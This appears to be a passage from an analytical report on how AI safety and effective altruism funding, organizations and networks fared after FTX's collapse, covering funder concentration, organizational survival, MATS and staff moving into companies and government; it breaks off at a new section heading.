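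Data for EA as a whole also suggest that other donors did not fully replace FTX's funding at first. According to a comment on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), grants for longtermism and existential risk fell 13 percent between 2022 and 2024. The post originally described a steady decline in all EA grants since FTX's collapse, but its author withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied figures for funders he had missed.

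### How concentrated the money was

The simplest measure of concentration is the largest funder's share of all grants, but it doesn't reflect how the rest is divided. The Herfindahl index covers every funder by adding up the squares of their shares, *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ², where each share is a fraction of the total. It equals 1 if a single funder pays for everything and 1/*n* if *n* funders pay equal amounts. Squaring gives large funders more weight, so a dozen tiny foundations hardly change the result.

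The best figures are Manifund's 2025 totals for eight active funders. Its total for Coefficient Giving, $409 million, comes from the public grant lists of two funds, one of which also covers catastrophic risks other than AI.

| Funder | 2025 grants | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72.2% | 0.522 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 10.6% | 0.011 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6.2% | 0.004 |
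| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | 5.3% | 0.003 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | 2.6% | 0.001 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 1.8% | under 0.001 |
| Manifund | $6M | 1.1% | under 0.001 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | 0.2% | under 0.001 |
| Total | $566M | 100% | 0.54 |

An index of 0.54 is equivalent to having 1.85 funders of equal size. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 0.18, although a charity with one generous donor is in a different position from a customer facing a monopoly.

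The result does not depend much on the choice of figures. Using Coefficient Giving's own total of $351 million gives it a 69 percent share and an index of 0.50. The table leaves out government grants, company programmes and some smaller donors, and it counts a small amount twice because one funder gave through another. Adding $200 million from sources outside the table would still leave Coefficient Giving with 53 percent.

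A bigger uncertainty is whose money it was. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the grantmaker directed over $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. That sum covers all causes, and the letter gives no separate figure for AI. Even if all of it went to AI, which is very unlikely, the couple would have supplied about 37 percent of the total in the table, more than three times as much as Longview directed from all its donors.

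Under Manifund's forecasts for 2026, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 54 percent and the index to 0.33, mainly because the OpenAI Foundation expects to start giving and Longview expects to give much more. But different funders can get their money from the same donor. Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding SFF's main 2026 round and is providing $29 million of its $63 million. He also offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new joint fund. Grantees have more places to apply than they had in 2023, but many of those places get money from Moskovitz and his wife.

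### Would someone else have paid?

Funding can make up a large share of the total and still be replaceable. People who think AI safety would have grown without its core can point out that governments and companies started paying for safety work within months of FTX's bankruptcy.

| Programme | Announced | Size | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute | April 2023 | £100M | A government team to study and test advanced models |
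| US National Science Foundation programme | 2023 | $20M over two years, $5M of it from Open Philanthropy | Research on reliable machine learning |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | over $10M | Evaluations and technical safety research |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10M | Technical research, including by students |
| Schmidt Sciences | February 2025 | $10M | 27 research projects, mainly academic |
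| UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | 2025 | over £27M, with several companies and foundations | Alignment research |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2026 | over $130M, still in preparation in June | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and effects on young people |

The British sum alone was more than the three main philanthropic funds gave in 2023. Companies also paid for their own safety teams. By one rough estimate, the teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller firm, Conjecture, cost $32 million in 2023 (range $19 million to $54 million), about as much as SFF gave to the entire field. Companies want models that follow instructions and do not embarrass them, so they would have paid for some of this research even without grants from effective altruists.

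Advocacy also had another source of money. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The institute therefore did not need Open Philanthropy's money when it published its open letter in 2023. This seriously weakens any claim that EA's core funders alone sustained the public case for AI safety.

The expected new philanthropists were slower to arrive. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, a forum post written after the collapse, predicted that more donors would come as AI safety became mainstream and would probably cover the worst gaps within a couple of years. It gave the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, as an example. The fund had once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found little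 sign of the money, and the promise no longer appears on the fund's website.

As late as July 2026, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the large funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. AI's prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors. The small funders that appeared soon after the collapse were mostly close to EA as well. In 2023, *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counted $8.5 million to $9.7 million in commitments from four of them, but did not establish how much of it was additional, and Tallinn partly backed one of the four.

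More outsiders have appeared since then. In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, hoped to raise about $100 million in 2026. The Packard Foundation, a large American foundation with no particular tie to EA, made two grants worth $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 for meetings between scientists on AI risk. These gifts support the view that new donors would eventually have come, but they arrived three years after FTX failed, too late to help any organization that ran out of money in 2023.

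### Work that companies and governments did not fund

The newcomers also wanted different things. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of just over $5 million. The forum, an association of leading AI companies, had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research. The OpenAI Foundation has no application process for AI safety work and, as of November 2026, had not published a list of its grants in this area.

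None of these programmes did much for people who wanted six months' salary to move into the field, or for new groups without university backing. They also did not pay for campaigns to regulate AI companies, which the companies had an obvious reason not to fund. Tallinn's stated priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. The Frontier Model Forum seems unlikely to fund such work in his place.

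The small grants mattered because some of the projects they started grew large. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026), four of its regrantors gave $143,000 in August 2023, when funding was scarce, to start Timaeus, an alignment research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, to which Coefficient Giving committed $160 million in 2026, its largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund chose this example to raise money for more regranting, and Timaeus might have found another first donor. Manifund also continued the use of regranting, the Future Fund's favourite method, after the fund's money was gone. Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, came from Manifold Markets, which had received $1 million from the Future Fund.

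The subjects that Open Philanthropy abandoned provide another test of whether AI's prominence was enough to attract money. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several of them, including the possible moral status of AI systems, the rationalist community and outreach to school students. If prominence was enough, new funders should have taken these over.

Other donors were available for work on the moral status of AI. According to Manifund, Macroscopic lists AI welfare as a priority, and Longview has a private fund for work on digital minds. Both were already close to EA. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, lost its largest funder and survived by appealing to its readers and other donors. In 2026 it started Lightcone Commons, and Moskovitz, whose foundation had stopped funding Lightcone two years earlier, agreed to put money through Commons. School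 programmes fared worse. The Future Fund had given $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship for promising high school students and $1 million to a similar project, but no large funder in Manifund's bulletin now lists such outreach as a priority.

AI welfare and the rationalist community found most of their other backers in the same circle of donors and readers, and no company or government programme took them over. This supports the view that a committed core kept the work going. That core was more than one foundation, since the work continued after Good Ventures stopped funding it. But the comparison has a weakness, because Good Ventures dropped these subjects partly out of concern for its reputation, and they may have put off outside funders for the same reason.

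Groups that study other global catastrophes shared many of AI safety's donors and had also hoped for FTX money, but ChatGPT did not make their subjects fashionable. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* reports that ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a catastrophe, had to shrink drastically, and that similar research centres had become smaller. The core did not protect every group that had depended on it. It also followed the excitement about AI, and Coefficient Giving cites rapid progress in AI and AI companies' revenues among its reasons for giving more.

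The two explanations are therefore difficult to separate. AI's prominence encouraged the core to give more, and the core's earlier grants had produced organizations able to use the money. The field probably depended on Open Philanthropy less in 2025 than in 2023. Without Open Philanthropy, the three main funds would have had less than $35 million for AI safety in 2023, and some of that came from Open Philanthropy anyway. By 2025 the other funders in the concentration table gave $157 million, nearly twice what all three funds gave in 2023. Losing Open Philanthropy in 2023 would have crippled the independent part of the field, while losing it in 2025 would have forced severe cuts, but to a level that people in the field had recently considered normal.

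### The risks of one donor family

The pause of November 2022 showed how quickly one family's finances could affect the field. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy stopped most new longtermist grants because FTX had collapsed and Meta's shares, on which much of Moskovitz's wealth depended, had fallen. It ended the pause early in 2023 after setting a new standard for grants. For about two months, AI safety's largest remaining funder was mostly closed to new projects for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. If Meta's shares had not recovered, the lean year might have lasted much longer.

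A grantee can also look more independent than it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five funders of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. Coefficient Giving alone granted it $28.7 million over three years, according to a grant record that Longterm Wiki (2026) copied from Coefficient Giving's website. If that grant was part of the $30 million, the other four funders supplied only a few percent. Kairos, which supports student groups and other training in AI safety, raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving without a similar list of funders.

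Grants this large make planning easier, and a struggling nonprofit would not refuse one to reduce funding concentration. But they also let the grantee hire staff whom no other funder could afford to keep paying. Redwood Research expects over $70 million from Coefficient Giving over two years. Per year, that is about as much as SFF and Lightcone Commons' first round could provide together if each gave Redwood a third of its money. If Coefficient Giving does not renew such a grant, the grantee will probably have to shrink, even if nobody thinks its work has become worse.

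Relying on the donor's judgement is as risky as relying on its money. Coefficient Giving has sped up its decisions, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Speed helps when new AI models appear every few weeks. But if that small group of grantmakers shares a mistaken view of which research is promising, it can shape most of the field before anyone with similar resources objects. Researchers who disagree have a reason to keep quiet, because offending the largest funder could harm them far more than offending a journal editor.

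In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that, by default, it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. The shares will go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither organization profits from companies that its policy grants might affect. This sensible precaution is needed because a conflict of interest at one funder could compromise most of the nonprofits that advise governments on AI.

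Coefficient Giving agrees that the field depends on it too much. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it argued that a wider group of donors would make the field more resilient and let it explore more kinds of research. It has since directed more money from other donors, but its own giving has grown so fast that a new donor giving $100 million a year would add less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026.

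## Which organizations and networks carried AI safety work forward?

Most of the organizations that worked on AI safety or supported effective altruism in October 2022 were still running four years later, and many new ones had started. The older groups trained some of the new ones' founders through fellowships, shared offices and student groups. But governments, companies and investors built much of the enlarged field and hired people who had worked for the movement's nonprofits. Only a few of those people have visibly kept acting for the movement.

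### How large the field became

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that AI safety employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022.

| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

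McAleese found organizations using Google and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on AI safety. He listed 70 technical and 45 non-technical organizations, with a few on both lists, and recorded when each began. An exponential curve fitted the technical field best, with the number of organizations growing by 24 percent a year and the number of staff by 21 percent. A straight line fitted the non-technical field well. He published only one staff figure per organization, so his curves for earlier years apparently rest on founding dates and may miss growth inside older groups.

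The count is rough, and may be too low for some groups and too high for others. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, with 10 staff and then with 40. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley thought his group had about 18 technical staff rather than the 10 listed, and pointed out that many academics and Chinese groups were missing. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on risks from advanced AI.

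The fivefold rise in non-technical staff is the least reliable figure. The non-technical organizations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 together employ about 290 people, nearly three times McAleese's earlier estimate for the whole non-technical field. Some of them have grown, but the earlier list was probably also too short.

McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical AI safety staff in 2025, and he counted 620, or 28 percent more. A more thorough search could account for part of the difference, but there is little sign of a contraction. Technical AI safety as a whole grew at least as fast as its earlier trend suggested, even if FTX's failure set back individual researchers.

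AI companies grew quickly too. One reader of McAleese's analysis estimated that the number of people working to make AI systems more capable was rising by 30 to 40 percent a year. If so, technical safety was growing more slowly than the industry. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that all the people focused on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

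Of the 69 distinct technical organizations on McAleese's list, 30 began in 2023 or later, and these employ about 40 percent of the technical staff. Some came directly out of older groups, as METR did from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Graduates of the MATS fellowship founded Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex and Cadenza Labs. METR and these four employ about a quarter of the staff at the new technical organizations, and the British government's AI institute employs another fifth. The older groups therefore account for a substantial part of the growth, though probably not most of it unless many of the remaining founders had similar ties.

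### Twenty organizations, four years later

The list below starts with twenty organizations that existed in October 2022 and follows them forward, because a list made in 2025 could easily miss groups that closed quietly. The twenty include the main funders and support bodies of the time, along with well-known research groups.

| Organization in October 2022 | Status in late 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
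| Future of Humanity Institute | Closed | Oxford University closed it in April 2024 |
| Global Priorities Institute | Closed | Ceased operations at Oxford |
| FTX Future Fund | Closed | Staff resigned in November 2022 |
| EA Funds | Merged | Joined the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Open Philanthropy | Renamed | Coefficient Giving since November 2025 |
| SERI MATS | Renamed | Now MATS |
| Fund for Alignment Research | Renamed | Now FAR.AI |
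| Forethought Foundation | Renamed* | Now Forethought, with a focus on AI |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Operating | Took in EA Funds |
| 80,000 Hours | Operating | Independent since March 2025 |
| Giving What We Can | Operating* | Independent, with fewer programmes |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Operating | Independent since November 2024 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Operating* | Moved from technical research to advocacy |
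| Alignment Research Center | Operating* | Its evaluation team became METR |
| Center for AI Safety | Operating* | Same name and purpose |
| AI Impacts | Operating* | Same name and purpose |
| Redwood Research | Operating | Same name and purpose |
| Epoch AI | Operating | Left its sponsor, Rethink Priorities, to become an independent nonprofit |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Operating | Lost its largest funder, then found others |
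| Constellation | Operating | Looking for a new chief executive in 2026 |

Asterisks mark organizations whose status is based on evidence from 2025. AI Impacts, for example, posted about its survey of AI researchers in October 2025.

Sixteen of the twenty organizations still exist separately, a survival rate of 80 percent. EA Funds merged into another organization, where its work continued, and counting it as a survivor raises the rate to 85 percent. If two of the six marked with asterisks have since closed, the rates fall to 70 and 75 percent.

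Three closures in four years amount to a loss of about 4 percent a year. That is close to the low end of the range for American peace groups after the Cold War, which had no event like the release of ChatGPT to help them. The survival of these organizations is therefore weak evidence of an unusually protective core. The closures are also weak evidence that the FTX collapse devastated the field, since only the Future Fund's clearly resulted from it.

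The true survival rate for all such groups is probably lower, because the list is biased towards organizations large enough for people to remember. A new group with two staff and a promised FTX grant would have been much more likely to close than Open Philanthropy. McAleese's technical list has the same bias. He gave closing dates for only three of its 39 distinct organizations founded by the end of 2022, and one of those dates was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical programme, not the institute itself.

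An organization's survival can also hide changes in its work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the oldest centres of technical alignment research and now campaigns for governments to act. Giving What We Can announced in *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* that it would close or hand over its local groups, its Canadian branch and several educational programmes. Both organizations kept their names, but anyone who depended on the discontinued work would have had to find it elsewhere.

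### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 and directed it throughout its existence. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* mentions Elon Musk among its donors. FHI's researchers studied existential risk when few academics took the subject seriously, and much of the field had adopted the institute's ideas by the time it closed.

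The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was in trouble well before FTX collapsed. In 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, stopped it from hiring staff or raising money. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes a former member's complaint of "gradual suffocation" by the faculty.

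The complaint comes from *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute's own final report. Anders Sandberg, a longtime researcher there, called it an epitaph and warned that it would be neither complete nor unbiased. He also put some of the blame on FHI, which he thought should have put more effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*.

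The dates make it unlikely that FTX caused the closure. An institute that cannot hire will shrink as people leave, whatever happens to its donors. But the final decision came after the FTX scandal and the publicity over Bostrom's offensive email, and either might have made the faculty less willing to relent. The institute's closing statement mentions only administrative problems, but this does not rule out such an influence, because neither side had much reason to bring up a scandal.

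Oxford hosted FHI and gave it prestige and a home among philosophers, but it also controlled the institute's budget and staffing. The women's office at the university in Bloomington was similarly limited by what its dean would allow. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, called FHI one of the quirkiest academic institutes in the world, and quirkiness is risky for a department that depends on a faculty's patience.

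The FHI work that survived best had already moved to other organizations. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI in 2018 and became a separate nonprofit in 2021. McAleese counted about 40 staff at GovAI by 2025, compared with 10 for FHI. GovAI does research and also trains people for policy careers, so newcomers still had a way into AI governance after FHI closed.

### The break-up of Effective Ventures

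Effective Ventures learned from the FTX settlement that keeping many projects in one legal entity was risky. According to Effective Ventures (2024), its British trustees decided in November 2023 to separate them all and expected this to take one or two years.

Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) records when several projects left the organization. GovAI left in November 2024, Forethought in February 2025, 80,000 Hours at the end of March, and Non-Trivial, which runs an online fellowship for teenagers, in April. Giving What We Can established its own charities in Britain and the United States.

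The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was slower to leave Effective Ventures. Its *EA Funds and CEA are merging* gave July 1, 2025 as the target date for the two projects to leave together as one organization. In early 2026, CEA reported in *Building sustainable momentum* that it was still part of Effective Ventures.

The British charity's income fell from £31.7 million to £12.1 million in the year to June 2025. Several large projects left during that year, and donors could then give to them directly instead. The charity's biggest property loss was on Wytham Abbey. It reduced the house's value in its accounts by £8.6 million and sold it for £6 million in November 2025.

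Separation made the projects legally safer, but they remained connected. The board members that 80,000 Hours (2025) announced after its departure included an employee of Open Philanthropy, the chief operating officer of CEA, and a deputy director at the British government's AI Security Institute. Open Philanthropy also paid some of the costs of separating. Its *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) records $460,000 for CEA's British arm and a further grant to the American one.

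The break-up made a lawsuit against one charity, or another settlement like the one with FTX, less likely to bring down the others. It gave the core much less protection against losing its main donor. If that donor changed its mind about funding them, several charities could still be hurt at once, and the trustees listed this among their main risks.

### Who the Ahmed study followed

Shazeda Ahmed began studying the AI safety community in 2022 with four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In Overthink's interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she said they started with the FTX Future Fund to find out who did this work. The fund failed during their research, so the team watched the community lose one of its main sources of money.

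Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the AI safety community through its career advice, research papers, forums, forecasts and prize competitions in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They wanted to know how people who shared certain moral beliefs also came to share ways of producing knowledge. A related project, which Princeton CITP describes, looked at the daily work of people trying to align AI systems with human values.

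Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk, had merged into a single community. Its activities helped sustain one another. A student might find the subject through a campus group, read about it on a forum, enter a competition and then take a job where colleagues had followed the same route. According to Ahmed, recruits came mainly from computer science, engineering, mathematics and statistics, with some from philosophy and physics. They read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

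The study found the community "still going strong" after the Future Fund dissolved, with members spread through technology companies, universities and policy organizations. In this important respect, its account fits the idea of an abeyance structure. The authors thought this dispersal would keep the community's ideas in public debate. They were critical of those ideas, so they had little reason to exaggerate the community's resilience.

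The researchers had a reason to stress the network's influence, however. Ahmed told Overthink that philanthropists' money had pushed AI safety into public attention, and she saw much of the alarm as hype. Because the study started from FTX's grantees, it was also likely to find people close to effective altruism, and more likely to miss someone who took up AI safety in an ordinary engineering department with no interest in longtermism. The researchers deliberately left out the neighbouring AI ethics community, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. Their study is good evidence that a network existed and kept working, but they did not measure how much of the field would have grown without it.

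### What forums, student groups and offices passed on

People outside the community tend to notice the forums first, because anyone can read them. LessWrong and the EA Forum let researchers publish ideas within hours, and others could build on them without waiting for a journal. Ahmed thought a sense of urgency encouraged this pace and noted that nobody formally reviewed the work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar complaint, that researchers avoided academia's drawbacks by building their own system but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. In abeyance, a forum that keeps its archives and regular readers can preserve ideas with few resources, as a library can.

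The forums seem to have been less important for recruitment. In 2023, Open Philanthropy asked 329 people what had most influenced their careers and let each name four influences without prompting. Most of them worked on catastrophic risks, especially AI, or seemed likely to. Asya reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that 25 percent named a university group, 20 percent named 80,000 Hours and 12 percent named an EA Global or EAGx conference. Only 4 percent named LessWrong and 3 percent the EA Forum, although 11 percent named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, much of which first appeared on LessWrong or a related blog.

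Sixty percent of survey respondents named at least one programme or organization that Asya's team at Open Philanthropy was funding. She uses this to argue for more spending on such programmes, but the result is partly due to the survey's design. Her team chose the respondents, and a funder's contacts are likely to have passed through programmes it funds. People may also overrate a memorable conference and forget the friend who first lent them a book. Most respondents had probably entered the field by November 2022, so the survey is better evidence of how the core built the field than of how it kept the field going.

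People who shared offices passed on contacts and advice. In Oxford, Effective Ventures, FHI and the Global Priorities Institute worked in the same building, Trajan House. Both institutes have closed, and Effective Ventures is winding down. In Berkeley, Constellation provides desks for several research groups and runs fellowships, while FAR.AI operates a similar space called FAR Labs.

One group could take over a useful routine from another, as the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which began in 2023, did with a weekly series of short talks. MATS's London team started the series at LISA and then handed it to LISA's staff, according to MATS's review of a 2024 programme. Researchers from Apollo and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, also spoke at LISA. The visiting fellows had a formal tour of Google DeepMind, where they could pitch projects to senior safety researchers. These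 activities required no central organization and resemble the loose networks in Bloomington more than the National Woman's Party's headquarters.

### MATS and the new organizations

MATS gives some of the clearest evidence of what these networks produced. It pays aspiring AI safety researchers to work with experienced mentors for about three months. Students at Stanford started it in 2021, before FTX failed. In an advertisement for its summer 2026 fellowship, MATS reported 446 fellows over four years and more than 100 mentors. It said about 80 percent of former fellows now work directly on AI safety or security and about 10 percent have helped found new organizations.

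Marius Hobbhahn's career drew on several parts of the network. Someone gave him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied machine learning to prepare for safety work and in 2022 received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He paused his doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023 and became worried that AI systems might deceive the people training them. He believed nobody was testing for this, so he founded Apollo Research to do it.

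Abeyance theory requires this kind of traceable transfer, in which a book, a grant and a fellowship from the older core led to a new organization. In MATS' survey of former fellows, one respondent said that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". The founders of Timaeus thought something like their research agenda would have appeared anyway, but that MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year.

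The Timaeus answer may be more typical of how fellowships help. ChatGPT would have drawn bright people to AI safety without MATS, but many of them would have spent longer looking for a mentor or a problem to work on. Saving a year is a smaller contribution than keeping the field alive, but it is valuable when the field changes every few months.

All these figures come from MATS itself, and people with good careers are more likely to answer its surveys. In an analysis of a later survey, MATS (2026) warned that responding was voluntary and that the results favoured engaged and successful former fellows. Still, the new organizations do exist, and their founders' routes are fairly easy to trace. In 2026, MATS expanded to three fellowships a year and added a track for people who want to start organizations or build the field.

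### 80,000 Hours turns towards AI

After years of offering career advice on several causes, 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. Effective Ventures' trustees described this as a strategy update "in light of recent technological developments". 80,000 Hours also started a video programme, which brought the subject to people who do not read EA forums.

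One in five people in Open Philanthropy's survey had named 80,000 Hours as an important influence, so the decision redirected one of EA's main recruiting channels towards AI safety. Forethought similarly shifted from broad questions about doing good to the transition to superintelligent AI.

Abeyance theory can partly explain this change, because 80,000 Hours had kept its staff, audience and methods through EA's worst years and could put them to a new use. But the staff changed direction to follow an opportunity created by advances in AI, whereas the theory describes organizations that shelter people until an opportunity comes. The decision helped AI safety but left EA's other causes with less access to recruits.

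### Moving into companies and government

By 2025, many people in AI safety worked for companies and government bodies that had their own reasons to employ them. McAleese's lists include about 110 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, probably an undercount. Another 135 worked for the British and American institutes and the European Union's AI Office, none of which existed in October 2022. Together these seven employers accounted for more than a fifth of his total.

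Several people who moved had been close to the old core. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Jade Leung, who had helped start GovAI, worked on governance at OpenAI before joining the British institute as its chief technology officer. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. A young researcher in Asya's account, named only as Gabe, led Harvard's AI safety student group, interned at Redwood Research and worked with ARC before several people persuaded him to join OpenAI.

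Their new employers count as host organizations in Johsua's sense only if these people stay in touch with one another and remain ready to act for the movement's aims. The best evidence that some do is the time they give to people outside their workplaces. MATS lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the British institute. Konstantin Sietzy, the deputy director on 80,000 Hours' board, also helps to govern one of the movement's recruiting bodies while working for the government.

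Some company staff have also acted together in public. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks without retaliation. Several of the current employees signed anonymously. The letter resembled the kind of demand on an employer that would have been familiar to the French trade unionists in Johsua's study, though most of the signatories had already left their companies.

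Evidence for absorption is just as easy to find. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave over Sam Altman's dismissal, so many safety staff must have been among them. When directors with EA ties were in open conflict with the company, most of its safety staff apparently sided with the company. They may still have cared a great deal about AI risk but thought the directors had handled the matter badly.

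In 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, to found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work. In *Casebash's Shortform* on the EA Forum, casebash called such moves a "massive burning of the commons" and worried that safety groups would have to be more careful about whom they hired. A safety organization trains its own opponents if people use what they learned there to speed up AI. But casebash was complaining about people who had been less worried about AI risk from the start, so the example doesn't show people abandoning the cause.

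MATS's figure of 80 percent cannot settle the question, because it includes jobs on company safety teams whether or not the person would ever oppose the company. Job titles do not help much either. Two people on the same team may run the same tests, one because she joined a movement to prevent catastrophe and the other because the job is interesting and pays well. The difference would show only if the company cancelled the tests. A useful study would follow everyone who held an AI safety job in October 2022 and record who changed employers, who still mentored newcomers and who spoke up when an employer weakened its safeguards, but nobody seems to have published one.

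On present evidence, the companies acted as hosts for a few people and as ordinary employers for most. The unions and housing campaigns Johsua describes gave French activists somewhere to continue their politics after their party had shrunk. AI companies, by contrast, hired safety researchers for their skills, during a boom when those researchers had plenty of jobs to choose from. The government institutes are a closer match in purpose, since their staff test models for dangers the movement had warned about. But civil servants cannot campaign against the government they work for, so they can preserve the movement's expertise more easily than its readiness to protest.

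Jan Leike's move shows how hard the two possibilities are to separate. He resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic within two weeks to lead similar research. He kept his aims, as a committed activist would, but he also had another company ready to hire him for similar work. Hardly any member of the National Woman's Party had that option in 1950.

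## Does effective altruism after FTX count as a movement in abeyance?

Effective altruism partly fits Taylor's description, though only for 2023 and 2024. It lost standing and shrank while a core of organizations and donors carried on. But that core changed its leaders often, had a weaker shared identity than the National Woman's Party (NWP), and never chose to stay small. AI safety work fits much less well because it kept growing. Interest in AI and a very rich patron explain more of that growth than abeyance does.

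### Temporality

Seven people ran five of EA's main organizations in October 2022. By the end of 2024, only two of the seven, Alexander Berger and Marcus Davis, still held their posts.

| Organization | Head in October 2022 | Next permanent head | What the departing head did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Howie Lempel | Niel Bowerman | Ran Effective Ventures' British charity, then joined Open Philanthropy |
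| Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) | Max Dalton | Zachary Robinson | Moved to an advisory role |
| Giving What We Can | Luke Freeman | Sjir Hoeijmakers | Stepped down once the charity was independent |
| Open Philanthropy | Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger | Berger alone | Karnofsky worked on AI strategy there, then joined Anthropic |
| Rethink Priorities | Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford | Davis alone | Wildeford concentrated on AI |

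FTX did not cause all of these changes. Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's explanation that he wanted to work only on AI. In *Stepping down from GWWC*, the charity's departing chief executive mentioned bereavements and a first child as well as 18 hard months at work. Dalton wrote in *Max Dalton transitioning to an advisory role* that he could not keep going as CEA's director and might burn out with no handover.

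The collapse disrupted 80,000 Hours. In May 2022, the organisation had announced that its co-founder Benjamin Todd would hand over to Lempel after ten years in charge (80,000 Hours, 2022). Within months Lempel was dealing with the crisis at Effective Ventures, and a stand-in ran 80,000 Hours until it appointed Bowerman, who already worked there (80,000 Hours, 2024).

Effective Ventures also replaced its trustees. Nick Beckstead, who had run the FTX Future Fund, had to recuse himself from so many decisions that a commenter on *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* asked why he took more than nine months to leave. Tasha McCauley and Claire Zabel left in early 2024, after about three and five years respectively. According to Effective Ventures' *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*, both had wanted to leave a year earlier but stayed to help the charity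 through the crisis.

Turnover was also high among ordinary staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA began 2024 with 34 employees, hired more than 20 and ended the year with 42, so at least 12 must have left. It lost 14 in 2025, when it grew to 66. If a third of the staff left each year regardless of how long they had been there, only about 15 of those 66 would have worked at CEA at the start of 2024. CEA considers most of the 2025 departures healthy, because the people who left no longer suited their roles or had performed poorly.

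However, many of the leaders who left these posts stayed in the same network. According to Open Philanthropy, Lempel led its first work on global catastrophic risks in 2014, then ran two of its major grantees, and later returned to manage all its work in that area. Robinson ran Effective Ventures' American charity before he took over CEA. These moves preserve contacts and trust, but they are a poor substitute for a leader who stays for decades, as Alice Paul did at the NWP. A commenter on *What next for the EA community in 2024* thought that leadership was changing hands and that too few people were stepping forward to lead.

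The donors have been the most stable part of the core. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have supported what is now Coefficient Giving since 2011, and Berger has worked there for more than a decade. Below him, the organization brought in "an almost totally new leadership team" in 2025. EA therefore has temporality in its funding and personal ties, but not in most of its senior posts.

### Commitment

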